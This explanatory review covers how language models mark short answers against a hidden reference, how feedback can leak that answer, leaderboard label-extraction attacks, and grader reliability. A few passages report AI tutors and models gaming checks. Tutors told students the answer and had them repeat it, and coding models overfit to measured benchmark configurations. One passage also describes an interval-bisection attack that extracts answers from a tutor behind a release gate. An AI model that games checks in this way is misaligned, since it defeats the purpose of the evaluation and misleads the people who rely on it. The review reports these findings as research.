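# How reliably language models grade against a reference answer, and whether they can keep it hidden

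## The task of marking against a hidden reference answer

Automatic short-answer marking uses software to mark written answers, from a phrase to a paragraph long, for content rather than style. The software is now often a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A teacher or tutoring system gives the model a question, the correct answer and a student's attempt, and the model returns a mark and comments. Often the student will try the question again, or the school will want to reuse it the next year, so the comments have to help the student without revealing the correct answer.

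A grader is a language model that assigns a mark, and the reference answer is the correct answer supplied to it. Many graders also receive a rubric, which lists the criteria or mark levels for earning credit. A leak is feedback that gives the student the reference answer, or a step the student should have found alone. Researchers call the general practice of using language models as assessors LLM-as-a-judge.

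Published definitions cover most of this task. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, treat the grader of a school mathematics exam as a function that takes a problem, a reference solution with a step-by-step rubric, and a student's response, and returns a score and a rationale. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, go one criterion at a time: their grader receives the question with its reference answer, one criterion and its maximum mark, and a scan of the student's page, and returns a number between zero and that maximum. Neither definition has a secrecy condition. A rationale is there for whoever checks the mark, so it can quote the reference solution freely. Feedback goes to the student. With that change the whole task is

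$$G(Q, R, C, A) = (m, F)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R$ the reference answer, $C$ the rubric if there is one, $A$ the student's answer, $m$ the mark and $F$ the feedback, and where $F$ must not disclose $R$. That last condition is looser than the rest, because a hint shades into a leak by degrees.

### A worked question

A 3-mark question might read, "A metal spoon and a wooden spoon have been in the same drawer all night. The metal spoon feels colder when you pick it up. Explain why." The reference answer, with one mark for each point, is "Both spoons are at the same temperature (1). Metal conducts heat better than wood (1), so heat leaves the hand faster when it touches metal (1)." Three students reply.

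| Student | Answer | Mark deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | "Neither spoon is really colder than the other. Warmth drains out of your fingers quickly through the metal because it lets heat pass easily, and wood hardly does." | 3 |
| Ben | "Metal is a better conductor than wood, so it takes heat out of your hand faster." | 2 |
| Carla | "Metal is naturally colder than wood. Its particles are tightly packed, so it stores more cold, and on contact this cold passes rapidly into the skin." | 0 |

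Asha makes all three points without using the words "conducts" or "temperature". Ben leaves out the point about temperature. Carla's answer sounds the most scientific but makes none of the points. Her first sentence contradicts the reference answer, and her second treats cold as a substance that metal stores and passes on.

Ben is the natural candidate for feedback. "You lost a mark because you did not say that both spoons are at the same temperature" is accurate and specific, but it leaks part of the reference answer. A grader could instead write, "You explain well what happens once your hand is on each spoon. Now think about the spoons before anyone touched them. What would a thermometer show on each, and how do you know?" This points Ben to the thin part of his answer and leaves him to supply the fact and the reason for it. Writing only "2 out of 3, something is missing" would leak nothing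 but would barely help him. A grader that refuses help, or makes it vague, when it could have helped without a leak is over-withholding, and a study that counts only leaks will miss this.

Carla is harder to correct without revealing the answer, because her mistake has one obvious alternative. Telling her that the metal spoon is not colder comes close to telling her that the temperatures are equal. Feedback would have to set her a task, such as holding a thermometer against each spoon, so that she can correct herself from the result.

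### Why accuracy, useful feedback and secrecy pull apart

A grader marks better when it can see the reference answer. In an early demonstration, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a long-superseded OpenAI model, judge two chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 judgments, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of them. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. A model can fail to mark a problem correctly even if it can solve it. At least one of the errors was on an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved correctly when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

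Useful feedback needs the reference answer too. In *Auto-marking*, a report on an early project to mark school biology answers by computer, Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes observed that marks alone are of limited use to students and teachers because they don't show exactly what was wrong. Ben's answer is wrong where it differs from the reference answer, and the more exactly the feedback describes that difference, the closer it comes to revealing the part he left out.

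Withholding the reference answer from the grader makes grading less accurate and doesn't keep the answer secret, since any model that can answer the spoon question can write the answer into its feedback without having seen a reference. Quoting the rubric is no safer than quoting the reference answer, because a criterion such as "states that both spoons are at the same temperature" restates that answer.

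A correct mark does not guarantee correct feedback. As Tonmoy and colleagues point out, agreement on an answer's total can hide disagreement on its individual criteria. A grader might give Ben his 2 marks by crediting him with the point about temperature, which he never made, and overlooking his point about heat leaving the hand. The total would be right, but the feedback would lead him to change the part of his answer that was already correct.

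How long the answer must stay hidden depends on the setting. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that shows a hint after a first wrong answer and a full worked solution after a second, so the answer needs to stay hidden for only two attempts. A university that reuses its exam questions may need to keep the solutions private for years.

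### Reference answers, rubrics and blind marking

A reference answer describes one good response, while a rubric describes what earns credit, including partial credit. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) note in *ALICE*, a German collection of 16,572 school answers to 112 questions, that most public datasets frame marking as comparison with the reference answer. This comparison measures how close an answer is to a top-mark response and gives little guidance on an answer that is half right. *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, by Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues, offers some support for this. They computed how similar in meaning each of 2,273 computer science answers was to its reference answer, and found that similarity correlated only weakly with instructors' marks, at about 0.5.

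Rubrics also differ. The spoon question has an additive rubric, in which the mark is the sum of the points made. ALICE has exclusive rubrics, in which each level has its own description and exactly one level applies to an answer. Of the datasets that researchers use most, according to Sun and colleagues, SciEntsBank, a set of school science answers, has reference answers but no level-by-level rubric, while ASAP-SAS has level-by-level rubrics but no reference answers. The two datasets therefore test graders on slightly different tasks.

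Blind marking is marking without seeing a reference answer or mark scheme. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared it with marking against the official solution. They used blind marking partly because Durham University does not release its exam solutions. For questions with a public solution, they prompted the grader to compare the response with the solution, award a whole number of marks, invent no criteria beyond what the solution implied, and credit a clearly correct alternative method. Asha needs that last instruction, but following it without inventing criteria takes some judgment.

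How much a reference answer helps depends on the grader. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), graders rated chatbot responses one at a time from 1 to 5, and were counted as correct when they gave the higher rating to whichever of two responses people preferred. A reference response raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% across eleven open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for the stronger pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The requests were open-ended, and a reference answer can contribute more on a task with a single correct answer, such as a physics problem.

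### From word patterns to prompts

Programs have marked students' answers against reference answers for decades, and the main change has been in how they compare the two. When Sukkarieh and colleagues began work in 2002, they wrote the comparison by hand. The examiners' key for a question on identical twins accepted "same fertilised egg", but students wrote "1 fertilised egg splits into two" or "the fertilised egg has divided into two". The researchers had to write a pattern of noun and verb phrases that would match both answers but reject one about one sperm fertilising several eggs. Later systems learned from marked examples, at first using crude features such as answer length and the number of words shared with the reference answer. After the arrival of BERT, a language model that researchers can train further for a particular job, they typically gave the system the student's answer and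 the reference answer together and trained it to predict whether they matched. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) say in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* that such methods need hundreds of marked answers for every new question to reach high accuracy. A prompted model needs few or none, since the teacher writes the instructions in ordinary language. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, add that prompted models can apply a rubric, which the older comparison methods could not.

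Older methods are still in use. On ALICE, Sun and colleagues found that models prompted without examples generally did worse than systems trained on marked answers. Rori used hand-written rules, which failed in a case that Henkel and colleagues describe. The question was 3² + 3¹, the expected answer was 12, and a student typed "=6+6 =12". The rules rejected this answer, but a human reviewer accepted it. The reviewer's mark was a judgement call, because 3² + 3¹ is 9 + 3 and the student's working does not follow from the question. A rubric that gave marks for method would have led to a different verdict.

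### Marking one answer and comparing two

Much of the research on LLM-as-a-judge concerns a different task, pairwise comparison, in which the model sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues distinguished this from single-answer grading, in which the model gives one answer a score, and described the drawbacks of each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 30 answers require 435 comparisons. Single scores may miss fine differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judging model changes.

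Marking means scoring each answer on its own. Ben's 2 should not depend on who else is in the class, and ranking Asha first does not show whether she earned 3 marks or 1. The best-known result in the field is Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence about marking because it concerns choices between two chatbot replies.

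It is unsettled whether models are better at pairwise judging or at scoring responses one at a time. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, every model was better at picking the preferred response when judging pairs than when giving single scores, by up to 18 percentage points. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), single scores matched or beat pairwise judging on all three datasets. That study used prompts with five worked examples for its single scores and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which may account for much of the difference. Pairwise verdicts can also look firmer than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave the paired responses average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference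 overall. The models still picked winners when the prompt required a choice, but on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed from one run to the next.

### Measures of agreement

Studies of graders compare the grader's marks with people's marks for the same answers. Percentage agreement, or exact match, is the share of answers on which the two marks are identical. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the two marks. Dividing it by the marks available gives fractional MAE, which allows errors on a 3-mark question to be compared with errors on a 10-mark question. Spearman correlation converts each set of marks to ranks and measures how closely the rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is unaffected by how generous either marker is.

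Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h,g} (h-g)^2\,n_{hg}}{\sum_{h,g} (h-g)^2\,e_{hg}}$$

$n_{hg}$ is the number of answers that the person marked $h$ and the grader marked $g$. $e_{hg}$ is the number expected if the grader had assigned the same set of marks at random. It equals the number of answers the person marked $h$ times the number the grader marked $g$, divided by the total number of answers. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

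Suppose three more students answer the spoon question and two graders mark all six.

| | Human mark | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ella | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Percentage agreement | | 67% | 83% |
| MAE | | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| QWK | | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Grader X is one mark out on Carla and one on Ella, so its squared differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Assigning the same marks at random would give an expected total of 15. Its QWK is therefore 1 − 2/15 = 0.87. Grader Y makes only one error, giving 2 marks to Carla's fluent nonsense. Its squared difference is 4 against an expected 17, so its QWK is 1 − 4/17 = 0.76. Grader Y scores higher on percentage agreement, the two tie on MAE, and Grader X scores higher on QWK and Spearman correlation. A teacher who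 worries most about rewarding confident errors would agree with the QWK ranking here.

Matching the average and spread of the correct marks is no evidence of marking well. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives those same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match perfectly, but the Spearman correlation is −1. A second marker could rank the essays correctly but mark each one two marks too low, and a third could give every essay 16, which matches the average but has no spread.

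| Marks returned | Average | MAE | Spearman | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 16 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |

The marker who doesn't distinguish between the essays at all does nearly as well on mean absolute error (MAE) as the one who ranks them perfectly. Even the marker who ranks them in reverse order has an average error of 4.8, which would look respectable on essays marked out of 100.

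Correlation misleads in the opposite direction when almost everyone does well, making accurate marks look bad. Desmarais and colleagues give an example with five predicted marks between 4.90 and 4.92 for answers that earned 5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5. Every prediction is within half a mark, but the Pearson correlation is −0.88. QWK has the same weakness. If five of six students deserve 3 on the spoon question and one deserves 2, and the grader gives its single 2 to the wrong student, percentage agreement is 67% and MAE is 0.33, the same as for Grader X, but QWK is −0.2. Albatarni and Elsayed show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK gives unstable or misleading results when marks are lopsided in this way, and that it also depends on the size of the dataset and the range of the scale.

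Percentage agreement depends heavily on how many marks are possible. Deng and colleagues had one model label SciEntsBank answers under increasingly detailed schemes. Agreement with the human labels fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and Cohen's kappa (unweighted, so all disagreements count alike) fell from 0.51 to 0.34. They did not rely on correlation for the five-label scheme because labels such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" have no natural order. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore comparable only when the mark scales and the spread of marks are similar. The studies also all treat the human marks as correct, which is doubtful wherever people mark the same work differently.

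## What theory says about the limits of marking and of secrecy

Two limits apply to every grader, however capable the model, and both follow from short calculations. Feedback that depends on the correct answer reveals some information about it, and a grader's expected agreement with human marks cannot exceed a level set by how consistently people mark.

### How much a verdict gives away

Information theory measures information in bits. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so it takes one bit to choose between two candidates and two bits to choose among four. A right/wrong verdict provides at most one bit on average, and it provides the full bit only when "right" and "wrong" are equally likely.

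The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options contains 2 bits of information. A student who guesses blindly and keeps hearing "wrong" has three options left, then two, then one, so three wrong verdicts reveal the answer. Those verdicts provide 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit, which add up to 2.

A longer list of candidates gives more protection, provided the feedback stays coarse. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, it contains just under 10 bits of information. With right/wrong verdicts, each wrong guess rules out only one number, so the student may need 999 tries to be sure of the answer. The first verdict gives only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is almost certain to be "wrong". If the grader also says "too high" or "too low", the student can start in the middle, halve the range each time and enter the correct number within 10 tries.

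Mathematicians call this kind of search interval bisection, and an attack on tutors has the same name. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, tried twelve ways of extracting answers from a tutor behind a release gate, a check that reads each drafted reply and decides whether the student may see it. Interval bisection still produced a leak in 4 of 40 attempts, as judged by a majority of three models. Each of the other eleven attacks produced at most one leak in 40 attempts.

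Marking each criterion separately can release more information than giving a total. With $m$ yes/no criteria there are $2^m$ possible sets of marks, so each attempt can release up to $m$ bits. On the spoon question, a total out of 3 has four possible values and carries at most 2 bits, while separate marks for the three points have eight possible combinations and carry up to 3 bits. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, counts information this way, adding the logarithm of the number of possible replies over all rounds. The count sets no useful limit for written comments, because the number of possible 50-word comments is enormous.

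The count also limits a student's chance of guessing the answer. Suppose the replies over all attempts can form at most $M$ different sequences. The student settles on one final answer for each sequence, so any given strategy succeeds for at most $M$ of the $N$ candidates, a chance of at most $M/N$. Each extra bit of feedback therefore at most doubles the chance. For example, one right/wrong verdict on a four-option question raises it from 1/4 to 1/2.

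Real candidates are rarely equally likely. Carla's mistake has only one obvious alternative, so she learns most of what was hidden from a single verdict of "wrong".

Feedback keeps the answer completely secret only if it is the same whatever the correct answer is, but then students can't learn from it whether they are right. Any feedback they can learn this from rules out at least one candidate, so a student with unlimited attempts at a finite list will eventually find the answer. A teacher can choose only how much information to release and when. With two attempts, half of blind guessers will answer the four-option question correctly, but only one in 500 will answer the 1-to-1,000 question correctly. Students can also share their results, so a class of 30 with two attempts each can test 60 candidates.

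### Leaderboards that leak their labels

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, and researchers have worked out its mathematics. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the organisers publish test examples but hide the correct labels. Entrants submit their own labels, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. The hidden labels correspond to reference answers and the score to a mark.

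Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no skill at the task. The attacker submits many random sets of yes/no labels, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes the majority label among them for each example. Each set kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With $k$ submissions against $n$ labels, the final score's advantage over chance grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, but the same submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

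A more finely graded score reveals hidden labels in fewer submissions. In 2017, a Kaggle competition asked entrants to sort cervical scans into three categories and scored them by log-loss, which depends on the probability an entrant gives to each correct label. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, chose probabilities so that every combination of labels for up to six scans would produce a different score, and read the labels off the score. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions and placed fourth out of 848 in the first stage, without trying to classify any scans. The labels contain $512 \times \log_2 3$, or about 811, bits of information, so each score revealed about 8 bits on average. In the final ranking, which included new scans, Whitehill placed 225th.

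Rounding slowed this attack, because each extra scan triples the number of label combinations and their scores get closer together. Whitehill could not work out the labels of more than six scans at a time. Adding noise to the scores is not a sure defence either. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) proves that for many common scoring formulas, a single score can in principle reveal every label, even with a known amount of noise.

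Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however often the entrant submits. By their formula, the displayed scores from 1,000 submissions then hold at most about 360 bits. Ordinary scores on 4,000 yes/no labels can take 4,001 values, or about 12 bits each, so 1,000 submissions could return up to 12,000 bits, more than the 4,000 bits in the labels. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the error in the Ladder's displayed best score is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the method and lowers the error to about $1/n^{0.4}$.

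The nearest equivalent in teaching is a test that students can retake. If a quiz of 40 true/false questions reports only the total, a student can switch one answer at a time, see whether the total goes up or down, and work out the whole key in about 40 attempts. A Ladder with a margin of three marks would prevent this, since no single switch from the student's best attempt could change the displayed mark. It would also over-withhold, by hiding real progress of one or two marks. The Ladder helps little with a single short question, because finding the correct answer is a clear improvement, which the Ladder reports.

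The Ladder's protection also weakens when people combine their results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Classmates who share their marks have the same effect.

Detailed feedback is a more serious problem for marking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, where many more submissions can be the best at something. For a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed to keep scores accurate over $k$ submissions grows like $\log k$, but once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, the data needed grows like $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, $\log_2 k$ is about 20 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000.

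Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of tests for language models, using a leaderboard that reported only improvements. An attacker who saw a score for each task finished first on the reused questions, but not on fresh ones, in 95.2% of trials. With only an overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. Marks by criterion are the school equivalent of scores by task, so the feedback that would show Ben which point he missed also leaks faster.

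These attacks show what a determined person could do, but ordinary use seems less harmful. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting, though they leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. Test sets can still be reused heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

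The problem can also arise without anyone cheating. Gallego had three leading models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping a new version only if it ran faster on a set of measured configurations. No prompt asked the models to exploit the test. Of the 53 programs that became clearly faster, 16 showed no comparable gain on a configuration held back until the end, and Gallego attributed only two of those failures to hardware limits. A student who keeps any revision that raises the mark is searching in the same way, and may get full marks without understanding much of the material.

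### What counts as a leak

Counting bits shows how much information feedback could reveal, but a study of tutors also needs a definition of a leak. The narrowest definition covers only the final answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) flags a hint if the answer appears in it as a stand-alone number. A simple program can apply this test, but it would miss "one less than 13" when the answer is 12.

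Wider definitions also include the decisive steps. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for tutors, protects the final answer and the key intermediate steps of the reference solution, but allows a tutor to describe what type of step comes next. The definition in *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the answer, an equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result.

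The broadest definitions also cover replies that don't state the answer but leave the student nothing to work out. Kadir counts a reply as a leak if it narrows the search so far that the student no longer constructs the key step. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, bar a tutor from laying out the whole path and leaving only arithmetic. Their rule also covers hints phrased as questions, because "what do you get when you factor out x?" already tells the student to factor out x. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, also count as a leak whatever a student could derive from all past replies together.

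The definition of a leak can greatly change the leak rate. Here are four possible replies to Ben, who didn't mention that both spoons are at the same temperature.

| Reply to Ben | Answer stated | Decisive step stated | Choices narrowed to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both spoons are at the same temperature." | leak | leak | leak |
| "Objects left in one place overnight settle to the temperature of their surroundings." | no leak | leak | leak |
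| "After a whole night in one drawer, could either spoon really still be warmer than the other?" | no leak | no leak | leak |
| "What would a thermometer show on each spoon, and how do you know?" | no leak | no leak | no leak |

The leak rate for the same four replies is 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how a leak is defined. The third reply is a question with only one sensible answer, so it leaves Ben almost no information to supply. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoids a single cut-off by placing help on a scale from validation only to a full solution.

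A hint's timing matters as much as its wording. "Metal conducts heat better than wood" gives the central idea to a student who has not started. Ben has already written it, so repeating it reveals nothing new to him, and Zhao and colleagues do not count confirming a student's own work as a leak. The same sentence would have given Carla the idea before she had tried to work it out, but her attempt shows that she thinks metal stores cold, so it now addresses a specific mistake.

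Macina and colleagues turn this distinction into a rule. A tutor may name the method once the student has proposed one, written a step, made a guess or described an approach that failed. Asking "how do I do this?" does not count as an attempt. The tutor may not give the final answer until the student has. Kadir's scheme also allows a full worked solution if a teacher or the platform has authorised it for that problem, but a student's claim to have permission does not count as authorisation. Rori shows a worked solution after a second wrong answer, which is a planned release of this kind.

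Whoever judges a reply therefore needs to see the earlier conversation and the rules in force as well as the reply. Tutors can exploit rules about who says the answer first. While training their tutors, Macina and colleagues saw some tell the student the answer and then ask the student to repeat it.

### How far a grader can agree with people

The second limit concerns accuracy. Reliability is how consistently different markers, or one marker on different occasions, give the same work the same mark. Validity is how well marks reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. A grader that gives Carla 2 marks every time is perfectly reliable on her answer but wrong. Yeadon and colleagues define validity more narrowly, as agreement with human marks in both size and order. Under that definition, unreliable human marks limit how much validity any study can demonstrate.

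The limit follows from a simple model of marking. Let a human mark be $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the average that an endless supply of similar markers would give and $E$ is random error. Let the grader's mark be $Y = U + F$, where $U$ is its own long-run average and $F$ its random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from the stable part:

$$r_X = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)}, \qquad r_Y = \frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

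If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they widen the spread of both sets of marks but add nothing to the tendency of the two to rise and fall together. It follows that

$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = \text{corr}(T,U)\,\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$$

Statisticians call this weakening of a correlation "attenuation". The expected correlation between grader and human marks cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, even if $T$ and $U$ match perfectly.

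An extreme case comes from a set of physics essays for which Yeadon and colleagues put the reliability of a single human marker at 0.035. They used the average of five markers as the reference, which helps, though not by much. If the variance of one marker's marks is 1, then 0.035 of it is stable and 0.965 is error. Averaging five markers keeps the stable part and divides the error by five, to 0.193. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.193), or about 0.15. The general rule for $k$ markers is the Spearman–Brown formula:

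$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A perfect grader, which returned $T$ for every essay, would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{0.15}$, or about 0.39, with this five-marker average. The average would need 111 such markers to reach a reliability of 0.8.

| Reliability of the human reference | Highest expected correlation, perfect grader | Highest expected correlation, grader with reliability 0.8 |
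|---|---|---|
| 0.035 (one essay marker) | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 (average of five) | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The 0.39 ceiling is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the single-marker reliability runs from −0.01 to 0.11, which puts the ceiling between 0 and about 0.62. The reliability measure also counts a marker's general severity as error, although severity does not affect a correlation. Using the average rank correlation between pairs of markers, 0.054, gives a ceiling of about 0.47. Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by its ceiling to estimate what it would be without marking error, but this ceiling is too uncertain for the result to mean much.

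Careful markers can still have low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences in quality, so it falls when the pieces of work are nearly equal in quality, even if the markers' errors stay the same size. Markers who are reliable on a mixed set of answers could therefore be unreliable on a uniformly good one.

An unreliable reference also makes average error misleading. Suppose one grader gives every essay its true mark, $T$, and another gives every essay the average mark without reading it. Measured against a reference with reliability 0.15, the perfect grader's root-mean-square error is still $\sqrt{1 - 0.15}$, or about 92%, of the other's.

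A reliable reference would remove these problems, but the marks could still be wrong. $T$ is what markers of a given kind agree on in the long run, so it includes any bias they all share, and the formula does not count that bias as error. If every marker gave Carla credit for her scientific vocabulary, the human marks could be highly reliable, and a grader with the same bias could match them almost perfectly.

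## Agreement with human markers on shared datasets

Some of the worst results from graders on shared datasets come from questions that human markers scored consistently. ASAP-SAS is a collection of school students' answers that the Hewlett Foundation released for a Kaggle competition in 2012. Its seventh question gives students an 876-word story and asks them to name one trait of a character called Rose, with a detail that supports it. Human markers agreed almost perfectly on these answers, with a QWK of 0.968, so a grader could also get close to 1. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports a QWK of 0.495 for GPT-4.

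Many students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping". Human markers easily saw that neither is a trait, since the first is a passing emotion and the second an action. In small replications of published experiments, Hardy found that models often missed this distinction. More detailed instructions, the full story and a request for step-by-step reasoning changed little, though Hardy reports this only as an anecdote.

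### What the datasets contain

Shared datasets let researchers test different graders on the same answers and human marks. Four older datasets appear in most comparisons, and the German dataset ALICE is a recent addition.

| Dataset | Answers | Subject | Supplied to the grader | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS | about 22,000 to 10 questions | school science and reading | rubric for each mark level | 0 to 2 or 0 to 3 |
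| SciEntsBank | about 10,000 to 197 questions | school science | reference answer | 2, 3 or 5 labels |
| Beetle | about 3,000 to 56 questions | introductory electricity | reference answer | 2, 3 or 5 labels |
| Mohler | 2,273 | introductory computer science | reference answer | 0 to 5 |
| ALICE | 16,572 to 112 questions | school science and mathematics | reference answer and rubric for each level | 3 levels |

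The answers are short. In ASAP-SAS, the average answer length ranges from about 24 to 59 tokens, depending on the question. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model splits text into.

SciEntsBank and Beetle come from a 2013 research competition, and their labels depend on the reference answer. Wang and Ormerod explain in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) that an answer is "correct" if it paraphrases the reference answer, "partially correct incomplete" if it gives some of the reference answer's content, "contradictory" if it conflicts with the reference answer, and "irrelevant" if it is on the topic but beside the point. Asha's answer to the spoon question would be labelled "correct" because it paraphrases the reference answer, but no label clearly fits a sound explanation that the reference answer doesn't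 contain. QWK does not apply to these labels because they are unordered.

Agreement between people varies with what they are judging. ALICE has two extra sets of marks, one for whether the student uses the target scientific concepts and one for skills such as reasoning. Sun and colleagues report a QWK between annotators of 0.72 to 0.86 for concepts, depending on the subject, and 0.65 to 0.78 for skills. A grader that scored 0.70 against people would beat a second annotator on the chemistry skills marks, but that score would be poor on question 7 of ASAP-SAS.

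### Hardy's meta-analysis

For a meta-analysis, Hardy searched for work that had used ASAP-SAS and found 205 papers, 75 of which had tested a pretrained language model on it. Hardy excluded 65 of the 75 because they did not report QWK, the standard measure for this dataset, or left out some of the ten questions. None of the papers that reported only some questions included the ones on which more transparent studies found low agreement. Hardy concludes that researchers are hiding weak results. Whatever the researchers' motives, results published for only part of ASAP-SAS probably overstate how well the models agree with human markers.

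Eight studies remained and supplied 890 results, each being the QWK of one model, prompted or trained in one way, on one question. Hardy fitted a regression that can be written in outline as

$$\operatorname{atanh}(\text{QWK}) = \beta_1 D + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 H + \beta_4 S + \dots + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{study}} + u_{\text{training}} + \varepsilon$$

$D$ is 1 if the model is a text generator and 0 if it is an encoder, $R$ is 1 for a reading question and 0 for a science question, $H$ is the agreement between human markers on that question, and $S$ is the logarithm of the model's size. The remaining terms describe how the model splits text into tokens. The function atanh, also called the Fisher transformation, stretches the scale near 1, where QWK values bunch together. The $u$ terms account for similarities between results from the same model, study or training method. In the fullest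 version, they take a separate value for each question, because a model can mark one question well and another badly.

How closely human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well models graded it. The estimated effect of human agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. The interval is wide because there are only ten questions, and collecting more results on the same questions would not add more values of human agreement. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. Close human agreement does not guarantee that a model will grade a question well, since models had trouble with question 7, which had the closest human agreement of the ten.

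Agreement was 0.21 lower on reading questions than on science questions (interval 0.03 to 0.37). Hardy attributes this to the need to interpret meaning instead of matching facts. Larger models agreed with people slightly more. Agreement also seemed to rise with the size of a model's token vocabulary and then decline, but vocabulary depends on model family, so the regression cannot fully separate their effects.

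### The gap between text generators and encoders

Hardy's most quoted result is that text generators underperform encoders by 0.37. An encoder, such as BERT, learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. To use one for marking, researchers add a small component that converts its output for the whole answer into a mark, then train the two together on marked examples, which is called fine-tuning. A text generator, or decoder, such as GPT-4, learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and it can write out a mark as text.

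The regression coefficient was −0.39 on the transformed scale, and Hardy got 0.37 by converting that coefficient back on its own, as tanh(0.39). The result is a difference in QWK only if the encoder's QWK is zero. At realistic QWK levels, the same coefficient implies a smaller gap, although the paper's abstract reads as though 0.37 were the difference.

| Encoder's QWK | Implied QWK of the text generator | Difference |
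|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
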